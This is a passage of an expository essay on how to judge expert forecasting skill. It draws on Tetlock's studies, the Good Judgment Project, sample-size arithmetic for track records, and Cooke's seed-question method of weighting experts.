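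The reason for the analysts' success is also uncertain. Arkes and Kajdasz attribute it to specific questions that the analysts had been thinking about for a long time, review by colleagues and superiors, and clear feedback. The first two are well documented. The events had clear outcomes, but Mandel and Barnes describe intelligence work as lacking systematic feedback on accuracy, so the analysts may not have learned much from being scored.

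Given this evidence, the claim that intelligence analysts as a profession perform poorly is untenable. The evidence doesn't show that they are good forecasters in general, and Tetlock and Mellers rightly warn against comparing groups that answered different questions.

### What a rating should cover

Even within this office, the result applies to only part of the work. Of the 3,881 judgments in the reports, about 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"), and 25% were explanations of events. Mandel and Barnes scored only the plain forecasts, so a policymaker can't use the 94% figure to judge an explanation of why a government fell. The figure also doesn't measure the skill of individual analysts, because managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often contributed.

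A rating of expert judgment should apply to a task described precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a new case belongs to it. The description needs to include the question, the information available, the time until the outcome and the range of cases. It should also include any review or tools the expert normally relies on, since performance may fall without them. "Auditing" is too broad to rate, but "deciding from a client's records and customers' replies whether this year's receivables are real" might be specific enough.

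Narrower task descriptions leave fewer past cases to judge by. Mandel and Barnes could score 1,514 forecasts only by pooling questions about wars, elections and alliances across two regions. If they had rated only forecasts of elections in a single country, they might have had a handful. Pooling is reasonable as long as performance is similar across the pooled cases, which someone has to check. A weather service that combined its hail and temperature forecasts would have an excellent overall record that misrepresented its skill at forecasting hail.

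## What political forecasting studies show

Apart from the stock market, long-range political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of an environment with no validity. We can test this example because researchers have scored tens of thousands of political forecasts, made from a few days to 25 years ahead. Some researchers also compared specialists with other people and with simple formulas, which helps show whether the failures came from the forecasters or the environment.

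### Tetlock's experts

In the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions of events from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes the study's design. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. Each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Most forecasts looked 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead, but few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by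 2005. The book's "long-term" forecasts are therefore mostly for three to five years, and its "short-term" ones are for one or two.

Tetlock scored calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well the forecasts told apart the events that happened and the events that didn't. Converted into percentages, the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces look like this:

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
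|---|---|---|
| Inside the expert's field, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Outside the expert's field, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Inside the expert's field, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside the expert's field, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Specialists had a slight advantage over outsiders in the short term and none in the long term. According to the summary in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Statistical models that predicted each outcome from its past values did much better than the experts.

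How the experts thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere with great confidence. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. But even the foxes did worse than the simple rules, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

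### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan, who usually defends experts against public opinion, thought Tetlock's choice of questions made experts look worse than they were. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately avoided questions that experts would find "dumb". This excluded the questions on which experts agree, which may be the ones they answer best. Caplan added in a later Econlib post (2007) that the questions were too easy for a random guesser, because Tetlock had divided the possible answers into sensible ranges.

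Suppose a question asks how much American prices will rise next year and offers three ranges to choose from. A random guesser will be right a third of the time, whatever the ranges are. An economist may not do much better if the ranges are below 2%, 2 to 3% and above 3%, but will almost always be right if they are below 20%, 20 to 40% and above 40%. The economist's lead over chance therefore depends heavily on how the ranges are chosen.

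Tetlock has since accepted part of this. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the 2005 study didn't show that the experts were no better than random guessers. They also argue that a fair test needs moderately difficult questions. If everyone gets a question right, the answers can't show who has skill.

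Caplan's objection is a good reason to ignore the comparison with chance, but it doesn't explain why formulas did better than experts on the same questions. It may partly explain why specialists did no better than outsiders. If outsiders often get the "dumb" questions wrong, leaving those questions out hid the specialists' real advantage. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Caplan's first post that he hoped someone would test the idea.

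Caplan also pointed to the study's one major comparison with people who weren't experts of any kind. Those people, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing.

### From failed forecasts to an unpredictable world

Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment because highly educated and experienced political forecasters consistently failed to make better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They argued that large-scale history is too complex to forecast, and called the task "simply impossible". For example, the 20th century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

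The comparison with newspaper readers is misleading, because the people who matched the specialists were experts from other fields. Undergraduates did much worse. The study therefore supports only the weaker claim that specialists were no better than other well-informed people. This may be because neither group knew anything useful, or because both knew the same useful things. The scores favour the second explanation, since both groups predicted about 13% of the variation in long-term outcomes, and that figure should be close to zero in an environment with no validity.

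The success of the statistical models also suggests that the political environment was at least partly predictable. Where the models worked, the experts were missing or misusing available information. But these models need a series of past values, so their success is better evidence that growth or government spending can be predicted than that coups can.

The difference between foxes and hedgehogs also suggests that political events are partly predictable. Foxes were better than hedgehogs at telling which events would happen, which they could not have been if nothing were predictable. Better calibration alone would not show this, because foxes could achieve it by being less confident.

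The thought experiment about the dictators shows that some of the most important events of a century are impossible to foresee. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular government's survival can be predicted over five years, which is about as far ahead as the evidence went. Tetlock and colleagues now say that the 2005 study had no data bearing directly on longer forecasts.

Some of the confusion comes from Tetlock's later summary, in a book with Dan Gardner, that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy compared this with the original scores and found that accuracy declined less than the phrase suggests. The share of variation that specialists predicted fell from 16% to 13%, while outsiders' calibration improved slightly.

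### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts worked alone, with no training in forecasting. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find out how much better people could do. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

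*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and the project paid them a small sum that didn't depend on their accuracy. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers could update their forecasts throughout that time.

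The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, with or without training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, in five teams of their own and called these people superforecasters.

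The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project used Brier's original, doubled version of the score, so a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
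| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, and working in a team reduced the error of untrained people by about 18%. Training and teamwork probably caused these improvements, because the researchers assigned most people at random. The superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams, but this difference is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy, then gave them a flattering title and excellent colleagues, and kept no group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison.

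The superforecasters also worked much harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating helps because events become easier to predict as they get closer, but it can't explain the superforecasters' whole advantage, since they were already well ahead in the first week.

### Did the best forecasters stay on top?

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the first year's best forecasters fell back towards the average in the second year, as most of them would have if they had merely been lucky. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that across all forecasters, scores in one year correlated with scores in the next at 0.65. The equivalent correlation for Kahneman's wealth advisers was 0.01. A correlation of 0.65 is far too high to be luck, though some of it may come from people's circumstances,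 because many forecasters had the same training and the same kind of team in both years.

The skill also seems fairly general. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. If their expertise were fractionated, they would do well on some topics, such as elections, and badly on others, such as wars. One explanation is that the questions all required people to find evidence, weigh it and turn it into a probability. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), intelligence and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did political knowledge. Forecasters who spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often also did better.

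Skilled forecasters can still do badly on any one question, so it takes many questions to detect their skill. In 2011 one question was whether a confrontation at sea near China would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such deaths had occurred over similar periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31.

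The project is less informative about feedback, Kahneman and Klein's other condition. Mellers and colleagues compare their forecasters to meteorologists and bridge players, who also get clear results repeatedly. But all the forecasters could see their own scores, and the researchers would have had to hide scores from some of them to measure how much the feedback helped.

The project also doesn't prove that gifted amateurs know more than professionals. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the project did 25 to 30% better than a prediction market, where people bet on future events, that included intelligence analysts with classified information. The project's official forecasts came from a formula that combined many people's estimates and made the result more extreme. The analysts' market combined estimates differently, so the gap is partly due to the method. *Comparing top forecasters and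 domain experts* makes a similar correction to its own text, crediting the project's best method of combining forecasts instead of superforecasters.

### How far ahead the skill reaches

Most of the project's forecasts were made one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy, so they aren't direct evidence about forecasts for ten years or more. The most relevant evidence comes from an unpublished report on the project, which measured how well forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Few questions stayed open for 375 days, so the comparison may depend on a small and unusual set.

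Kahneman and Klein were writing about long-range forecasts, so their conclusion may still be right, but these results show that the experts' failure doesn't prove the task is impossible. If the researchers had studied only ordinary forecasters, they could have concluded that politics is unpredictable a year ahead. The superforecasters predicted events in the same world, equally far ahead, and did much better. We would need other evidence to know whether anyone can do the same over decades.

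### Forecasts for 25 years

Some of that evidence became available in 2022, when the last of the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 came due. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or a region would break away. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants, who were well-educated generalists.

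The table uses the ordinary Brier score, not the doubled one. One column shows the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the share of cases in which a change occurred. This is a demanding standard, because nobody in 1997 could have known that share.

| Forecast | Share of cases with a change | Always predicting that share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
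| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than generalists at forecasting which countries would become nuclear powers within 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' warnings were also more accurate. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

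Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. In their 25-year forecasts, they assigned an average probability of 37% to the changes that occurred, slightly less than the generalists' 41%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how much is known about causes. A country needs particular materials and facilities to build a nuclear bomb, and a forecaster can ask whether it has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened and whether allies or sanctions could hold it back. Political science has no comparable checklist for predicting when a region will secede. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

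### How much the 25-year results can bear

The specialists' lead on proliferation is less certain than the paper's statistical tests make it look, mainly because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Even these three cases weren't independent, since Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests followed India's earlier that year. The statistical tests also treat each combination of country and period as a separate case, although a country that goes nuclear within 10 years has necessarily done so within 25.

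Tetlock and colleagues report other weaknesses in the study. There were at most 15 proliferation specialists, and they spent only about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so people had to round small risks, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the specialists did well by dismissing obvious non-candidates such as Sweden. They looked only at the hard cases, and the specialists still led. The strictest version counted only the three countries that went nuclear. It is a weak check, because anyone who gave high probabilities to every country would have passed. The broader versions, which added Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, are more convincing because they also penalise false alarms.

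The result also depends on how events happened to turn out. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. We can't tell from one outcome whether 5% was a good estimate or a lucky one.

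### Does accuracy decline with time?

Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this growth comes from there being more changes to predict over longer periods, not from fading knowledge. Almost nothing changes over five years, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" scores very well. The same forecaster would miss more changes over 25 years.

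Much of this effect disappears when each score is compared with a baseline, the score for always predicting the actual share of changes. The proliferation specialists did no better than the baseline at five years, but at 25 years their error was only half the baseline's. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third below the baseline at five and ten years, but only about a tenth below it at 25. By this measure, forecasters' useful knowledge faded over 25 years on borders but not on nuclear weapons. These comparisons are rough because the scores are rounded and the number of events is small.

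### One label for several tasks

The border forecasts are a counterexample to Kahneman and Klein's reasoning. Specialists did no better than other well-informed people, as in the 2005 study, but both groups beat a standard that used information from the future. Borders were therefore partly predictable, and non-specialists also had the knowledge needed to predict them.

Whom to ask for a long-range political forecast therefore depends on the subject. It makes sense to ask a specialist about nuclear proliferation, but a well-read generalist would do as well on borders and would probably be easier to find. Averaging several people's forecasts helped on both subjects, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. It would be foolish to rely on anyone for some questions, and Tetlock and colleagues give the example of naming the American president 25 years in advance.

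The proliferation result also complicates the condition about feedback. No one in 1997 could have practised on many 25-year forecasts with known results. The specialists must have relied on other knowledge, such as how countries acquire weapons and, from years of observation, which ones were trying. That knowledge rests on feedback about smaller questions that were resolved sooner, much of it gathered by other people. It can carry over to long-range forecasts if the causes stay the same, but a forecaster can't confirm that they will.

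### Forecasts about technology and AI

Technology is harder to forecast over the long range because the thing being forecast may not exist yet. Open Philanthropy looked for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would progress by 2000 from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then computers could beat the world chess champion but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation. The forecasters didn't say what they meant by a high IQ, so it is unclear whether they were right.

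Modern forecasters can write more precise questions, but they still have to decide how much they can learn from the past. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened. Kokotajlo, writing for a group that studies the future of AI, recommends the same habit but concedes that the Good Judgment Project doesn't show how predictable AI is, because its questions were mostly about politics within the next year.

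Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable. They ask whether the best forecasters are adapted to ordinary conditions and so more vulnerable to a break with the past. In AI, such a break would affect many forecasts at once. If the pace of progress doubles, someone who assumed it would stay the same will be too cautious on most of 50 questions about what AI systems will be able to do. The 50 results would mostly test that one assumption, even though they would look like a long track record.

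## The difference between learning a skill and proving it

In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation knew something useful about which countries would build a bomb, but nobody could have proved it until 2022. Developing a skill is different from showing that a particular person has it. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are about developing skill. Readers can easily assume they cover proof too, because a judge often learns from the same results an examiner would use to score her.

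A task is learnable if people can get better at it through experience or teaching. It is checkable if someone can find out cheaply, quickly and surely whether the decisions were right. All four combinations exist:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Estimating what dose of a new chemical would harm people |
| Barely learnable | Picking shares that will rise tomorrow | Working out how the 20th century would have gone without Hitler |

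An investor who picks a share every evening knows by the next evening whether it rose. If Kahneman and Klein are right about share prices, the 250 or so results she gets in a year will teach her almost nothing about picking shares. But her clients can use those results to judge her skill. If she was right about half the time, 250 results are enough to rule out a true success rate of 60%. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists investment managers in the United States and Taiwan among the professionals whose predictions researchers have found inaccurate.

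A toxicologist may have spent decades learning how similar chemicals affect animals, with good feedback, but nobody will poison people to test her estimate of a chemical's effect on humans. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report the view that such questions are ideal for expert judgment because their answers can be measured in theory but not in practice. Many professionals are in the same position when they apply what they learned from common cases to a rare one where no one will ever score their judgment.

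Learning and checking can also happen separately, because the learner needs to see the results to improve, while an evaluator needs to see them to judge the learner's skill. A hospital that secretly scores a doctor's diagnoses can find out how good she is without teaching her anything. A trainee who works through old scans alone may become very good at reading them but leave no record of it.

Some judgments are hard to check only because of how people express them. The old long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy examined were often vague and rarely came with a stated level of confidence, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with. Forecasters can avoid these problems by writing better questions, but they still have to wait until 2050 to check a forecast about 2050.

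### What one outcome shows

The woman who jumped from the overpass survived, even though she slid through the belt the rescue commander had chosen. If we judged his decision by its outcome, we would recommend the belt to other crews. Whether a decision is good depends on what the person knew and could have done at the time, but its outcome also depends on luck. Someone who turns down a bet with a 90% chance of doubling her money has probably made a mistake, even if the bet would have lost.

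One success is weak evidence of skill. Suppose that half the advisers in a firm are right 60% of the time and the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. We pick an adviser at random, and her first prediction comes true. The chance that she is one of the skilled advisers rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Even ten correct predictions in a row would raise it only to about 86%.

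We can learn more from a single outcome if the judge was very confident. A forecaster who says an event is impossible is wrong if it happens, but one who gives it a 10% chance may have been right, since one in ten such events should happen. Luck also matters less when we can inspect the answer itself. Anyone who hears "sky" can see that it solves Kahneman and Klein's word puzzle, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line without asking how often its author is right.

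Kahneman made a related point about noise, his term for unwanted variation in judgments. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, he says we can't identify noise in a single judgment and have to look at a set of them. A fingerprint analyst who declares a match may seem reliable until someone shows her the same prints again and she reaches a different conclusion.

Decisions that people make only once, such as whether to merge two companies, remain a problem. In WBUR's *Cutting through the noise to explore human judgement* (2021), Kahneman proposes treating a unique decision as a repeated decision that happens only once. If a procedure improves repeated decisions, he sees every reason to expect it to improve unique ones too. This is a sensible way to choose a procedure, but it is an extrapolation, and it can't show whether the merger was a good idea.

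### How many cases a track record needs

To tell a skilled adviser from a lucky one, we need to score many of her predictions. How many depends on how often we are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a test that a coin-tosser would pass 5% of the time and a skilled judge would pass 80% of the time. If p is the skilled judge's true accuracy, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

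The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard statistical values for the 5% and 80% we chose. The table's last column shows how long the test takes if the judge makes one decision a month and each outcome is known five years later.

| True accuracy | Cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 56 years |
| 60% | 153 | almost 18 years |
| 70% | 37 | 8 years |
| 80% | 15 | 6 years |

Halving a judge's lead over a coin flip roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to show that the lead isn't luck. A small lead can still be valuable. An investor who was right 55% of the time on even bets could become very rich long before anyone was sure she was skilled.

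Most of the 18 years is spent collecting 153 decisions at one a month, and the five-year delay accounts for the rest. If the same judge made one decision a day, the test would take about five years and five months. For rare decisions with slow outcomes, having the judge make predictions about many similar cases may therefore help more than looking for faster results.

The table also assumes that the cases are independent, which real decisions often aren't. If a manager approves 153 loans in the same town and its only factory closes, many of them will fail together. Even if the judge's successes correlate with one another at only 0.05, 153 cases contain about as much information as 18 independent ones.

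People usually notice a track record because it is impressive, but the 5% error rate applies only to a judge we chose before seeing her results. If 1,000 people guess by tossing coins, about 50 will pass the test. We can correct for this by testing the winners again on new cases, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters.

Statisticians can also make the test stricter when they run it many times. *The copier line*, a forum post, does this for 527 entries in a benchmark of AI forecasting. Two beat prediction market prices on an ordinary test, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. The post also describes an AI model whose forecasts almost perfectly matched the market prices it had been shown (0.994, where 1 is a perfect match). A system like that could earn an excellent record by copying. That record would be a good reason to trust its forecasts when it has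 a market price to copy, but not when there is no market.

Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong answers gives more information about skill from each case, because a forecaster who says 95% has taken a bigger risk than one who says 55%. Proving skill still takes a lot of questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers with enough money to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

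Proving a skill is worthwhile only if the skill lasts longer than the proof takes. The best political forecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, but if proving a judge's skill takes 18 years, both the judge and her field may have changed by then. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found very few public records of forecasts more than a year ahead, so it is hard to know how long such skill lasts.

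### Clean records and rare failures

Some experts work to prevent rare events. Suppose an inspector has approved 300 boilers and none has failed. If 1% of the boilers she approves would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So we can be 95% confident that her failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, a quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

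The record can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%, which would be alarming for boilers. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 boilers without a failure. The cases would also have to resemble the ones we care about. We can learn little from 300 mild winters about how the boilers will behave in extreme cold.

Worse, the inspector's clean record may not reflect any skill. If only 1 boiler in 500 is defective, someone who approved every boiler without looking would have a 55% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. Her employer could learn more about whether she can spot a defect from 20 boilers with known defects, slipped in among sound ones, than from 300 ordinary inspections.

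### Seed questions

The planted boilers let us test a judge without waiting for real failures, but some judgments will never have an outcome to check. In *Noise* (2021), as summarised by ReadinGraphics, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish verifiable judgments, such as an estimate of tomorrow's temperature, from non-verifiable ones, such as an estimate of what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected.

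Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model, the best-known way to test experts on questions of the second kind. Colson and Cooke describe it in detail. Analysts mix the questions they care about with seed questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. The analysts score the experts on the seed questions and use the scores to decide how much weight to give each expert's answers to the other questions.

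For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest, so she is 90% sure that it lies between the lowest and the highest. Over ten seed questions, she should expect about one true value to fall outside this range. If her probabilities are right, three or more will fall outside only 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

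The calibration score, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy, is a probability of this kind. It measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses her middle number as well as the ends of the range.

An expert could include the truth by giving very wide ranges, so analysts also calculate an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. If the question is what share of a population has been exposed to a hazard, "between 5% and 10%" is much more useful than "between 3% and 90%". Analysts multiply the information score by the calibration score. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or millions, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Experts below a certain calibration score get no weight.

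Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Researchers wanted to know what fishing there would have been worth if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ships had never brought the species in, a value nobody can observe. They put 41 such questions and forecasts to nine experts, along with 13 seed questions on matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published.

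All nine experts had strong credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to around a billionth. An equally weighted average of all nine scored 0.04. The performance-weighted average used only two of the experts and scored 0.93. The two averages gave similar central estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted one had ranges about a third wider.

Most experts in other studies were also poorly calibrated. In 33 studies between 2006 and 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001. Most panels included at least one well-calibrated expert, but about a fifth had none.

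### Do seed questions predict performance elsewhere?

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, report that performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 76 of 78 studies when analysts tested it on the same seed questions they used to set the weights. This test favors performance weighting, because the analysts have already given more weight to the experts who did well on those questions.

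A fairer method is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the others. On this test, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 more recent studies, far more than luck would explain. But this only shows that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others. It matters most whether they also do well on the real questions, and researchers have rarely been able to test that. Only two of 45 earlier studies later obtained answers to the real questions, and none of the 33 did.

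How well a test predicts an expert's performance on the real questions depends on the test questions. Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts are no better at them than anyone else and their answers don't predict how they will do in their own field. Hemming and colleagues recommend questions that require the same knowledge as the real ones, are preferably about the future, and have been reviewed by at least two people who know the field. In their study of the Great Barrier Reef, weighting experts by their test performance could improve the estimates, but they stress that this isn't guaranteed in advance.

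Even well-chosen seed questions can fail to reveal an expert's mistake. A biologist may know exactly how much fish people catch in the Great Lakes and still be wrong about how much they would catch without the invasive species. The seed questions test what she knows about the lakes as they are, but the real question also depends on her theory of cause and effect. If every expert learned the same wrong theory, even the best scorers will get the real question wrong.

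Ten questions are also too few to catch moderate overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, she has a 35% chance of missing four or more out of ten. The test is much better at catching severe overconfidence. An expert whose ranges contain the truth only half the time has an 83% chance of missing four or more.

Researchers have also tried to predict forecasting skill from general mental ability, an approach that needs no seed questions about the field. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) present a one-hour test that they say explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. A post about the test in the newsletter Telling the Future puts the figure lower, at over 60% for the full test and about 40% for the mental tasks alone, which include continuing patterns and updating probabilities. The full test includes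 some real forecasts, so it takes at least a month to score. The test is better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best.

### Consistent but wrong

When there are no outcomes and no suitable seed questions, an examiner can still look for signs that an expert is doing something systematic. Shanteau, who drew up the lists of good and bad professions, and his fellow psychologist David Weiss proposed two minimum requirements. An expert should give similar answers to similar cases and different answers to different ones. Their index, named after the statistician William Cochran as well as themselves, combines the two:

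CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much an expert's ratings vary between cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the same case comes up again. Both are usually measured as variances.

Suppose a doctor rates three patients' risk of heart failure twice, without realising they are the same patients. She gives the first 20 and 24, the second 50 and 54, and the third 80 and 84. Her average ratings of 22, 52 and 82 have a variance of 900, and the variance within each pair is 8, so the ratio is about 113. A second doctor gives 40 and 60, 50 and 30, and 60 and 80. His ratio is only about 1.2, because his ratings of the same patient differ almost as much as his ratings of different patients.

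The second doctor's performance is not unusual. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart.

Suppose the first doctor has the scale upside down and gives the healthiest patient the highest risk. Her score would still be 113. A recruiter who rated candidates by height would also score very well, since people's heights differ and each person's stays the same. This happens because error has two parts, bias and noise, as Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Repeating cases reveals only the noise, because a judge who is always 20 points too high is perfectly consistent.

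The index is therefore more useful for rejecting experts than for accepting them. A judge who contradicts herself must be wrong at least some of the time, and random inconsistency limits how accurate she can be. If her two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, her accuracy can't be higher than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. In jobs where most people are trying to judge the right thing, they may differ mainly in how noisy their judgments are, and consistency will then predict accuracy quite well. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of experienced golfers in which putting accuracy correlated strongly with a combined measure of consistency and discrimination. But golfers can see the hole they are aiming for, so the result may not carry over to jobs where people can't tell whether they are judging the right thing.

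### Coherence and accuracy

Another check is whether a person's judgments are coherent, meaning that their probabilities fit together logically. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a government will fall this year and a 20% chance that it will fall within two years, at least one of the figures is wrong, and we know this without waiting for the outcome. But coherent probabilities can still be very inaccurate. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of snow in Cairo tomorrow and a 10% chance of no snow is coherent, even though snow is very rare there.

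Most earlier studies had found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, though in some, giving more weight to coherent people made group forecasts over 30% more accurate. Mellers and colleagues took people whose accuracy was already known and tested them on the other standards. They gave two online surveys to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates. The first had 340 participants and the second had 343, and some people took both.

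To measure consistency and discrimination, the researchers asked respondents to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" when applied to various events, such as a North Korean missile launch. They measured coherence with probability problems. In one, 10 of 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, but so do 40 of the others. Respondents had to give the chance that a new person who tests positive has HIV, which is 10 out of 50, or 20%. In the second survey, 78% of the superforecasters got it right, compared with 49% of the ordinary forecasters and 44% of the undergraduates.

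Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. They made larger distinctions between the extreme phrases and gave narrower ranges for what a phrase could mean. A score combining all the measures correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for the unreliability of the tests raises these figures to 0.73 and 0.84. Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be a more unified ability than psychologists had thought.

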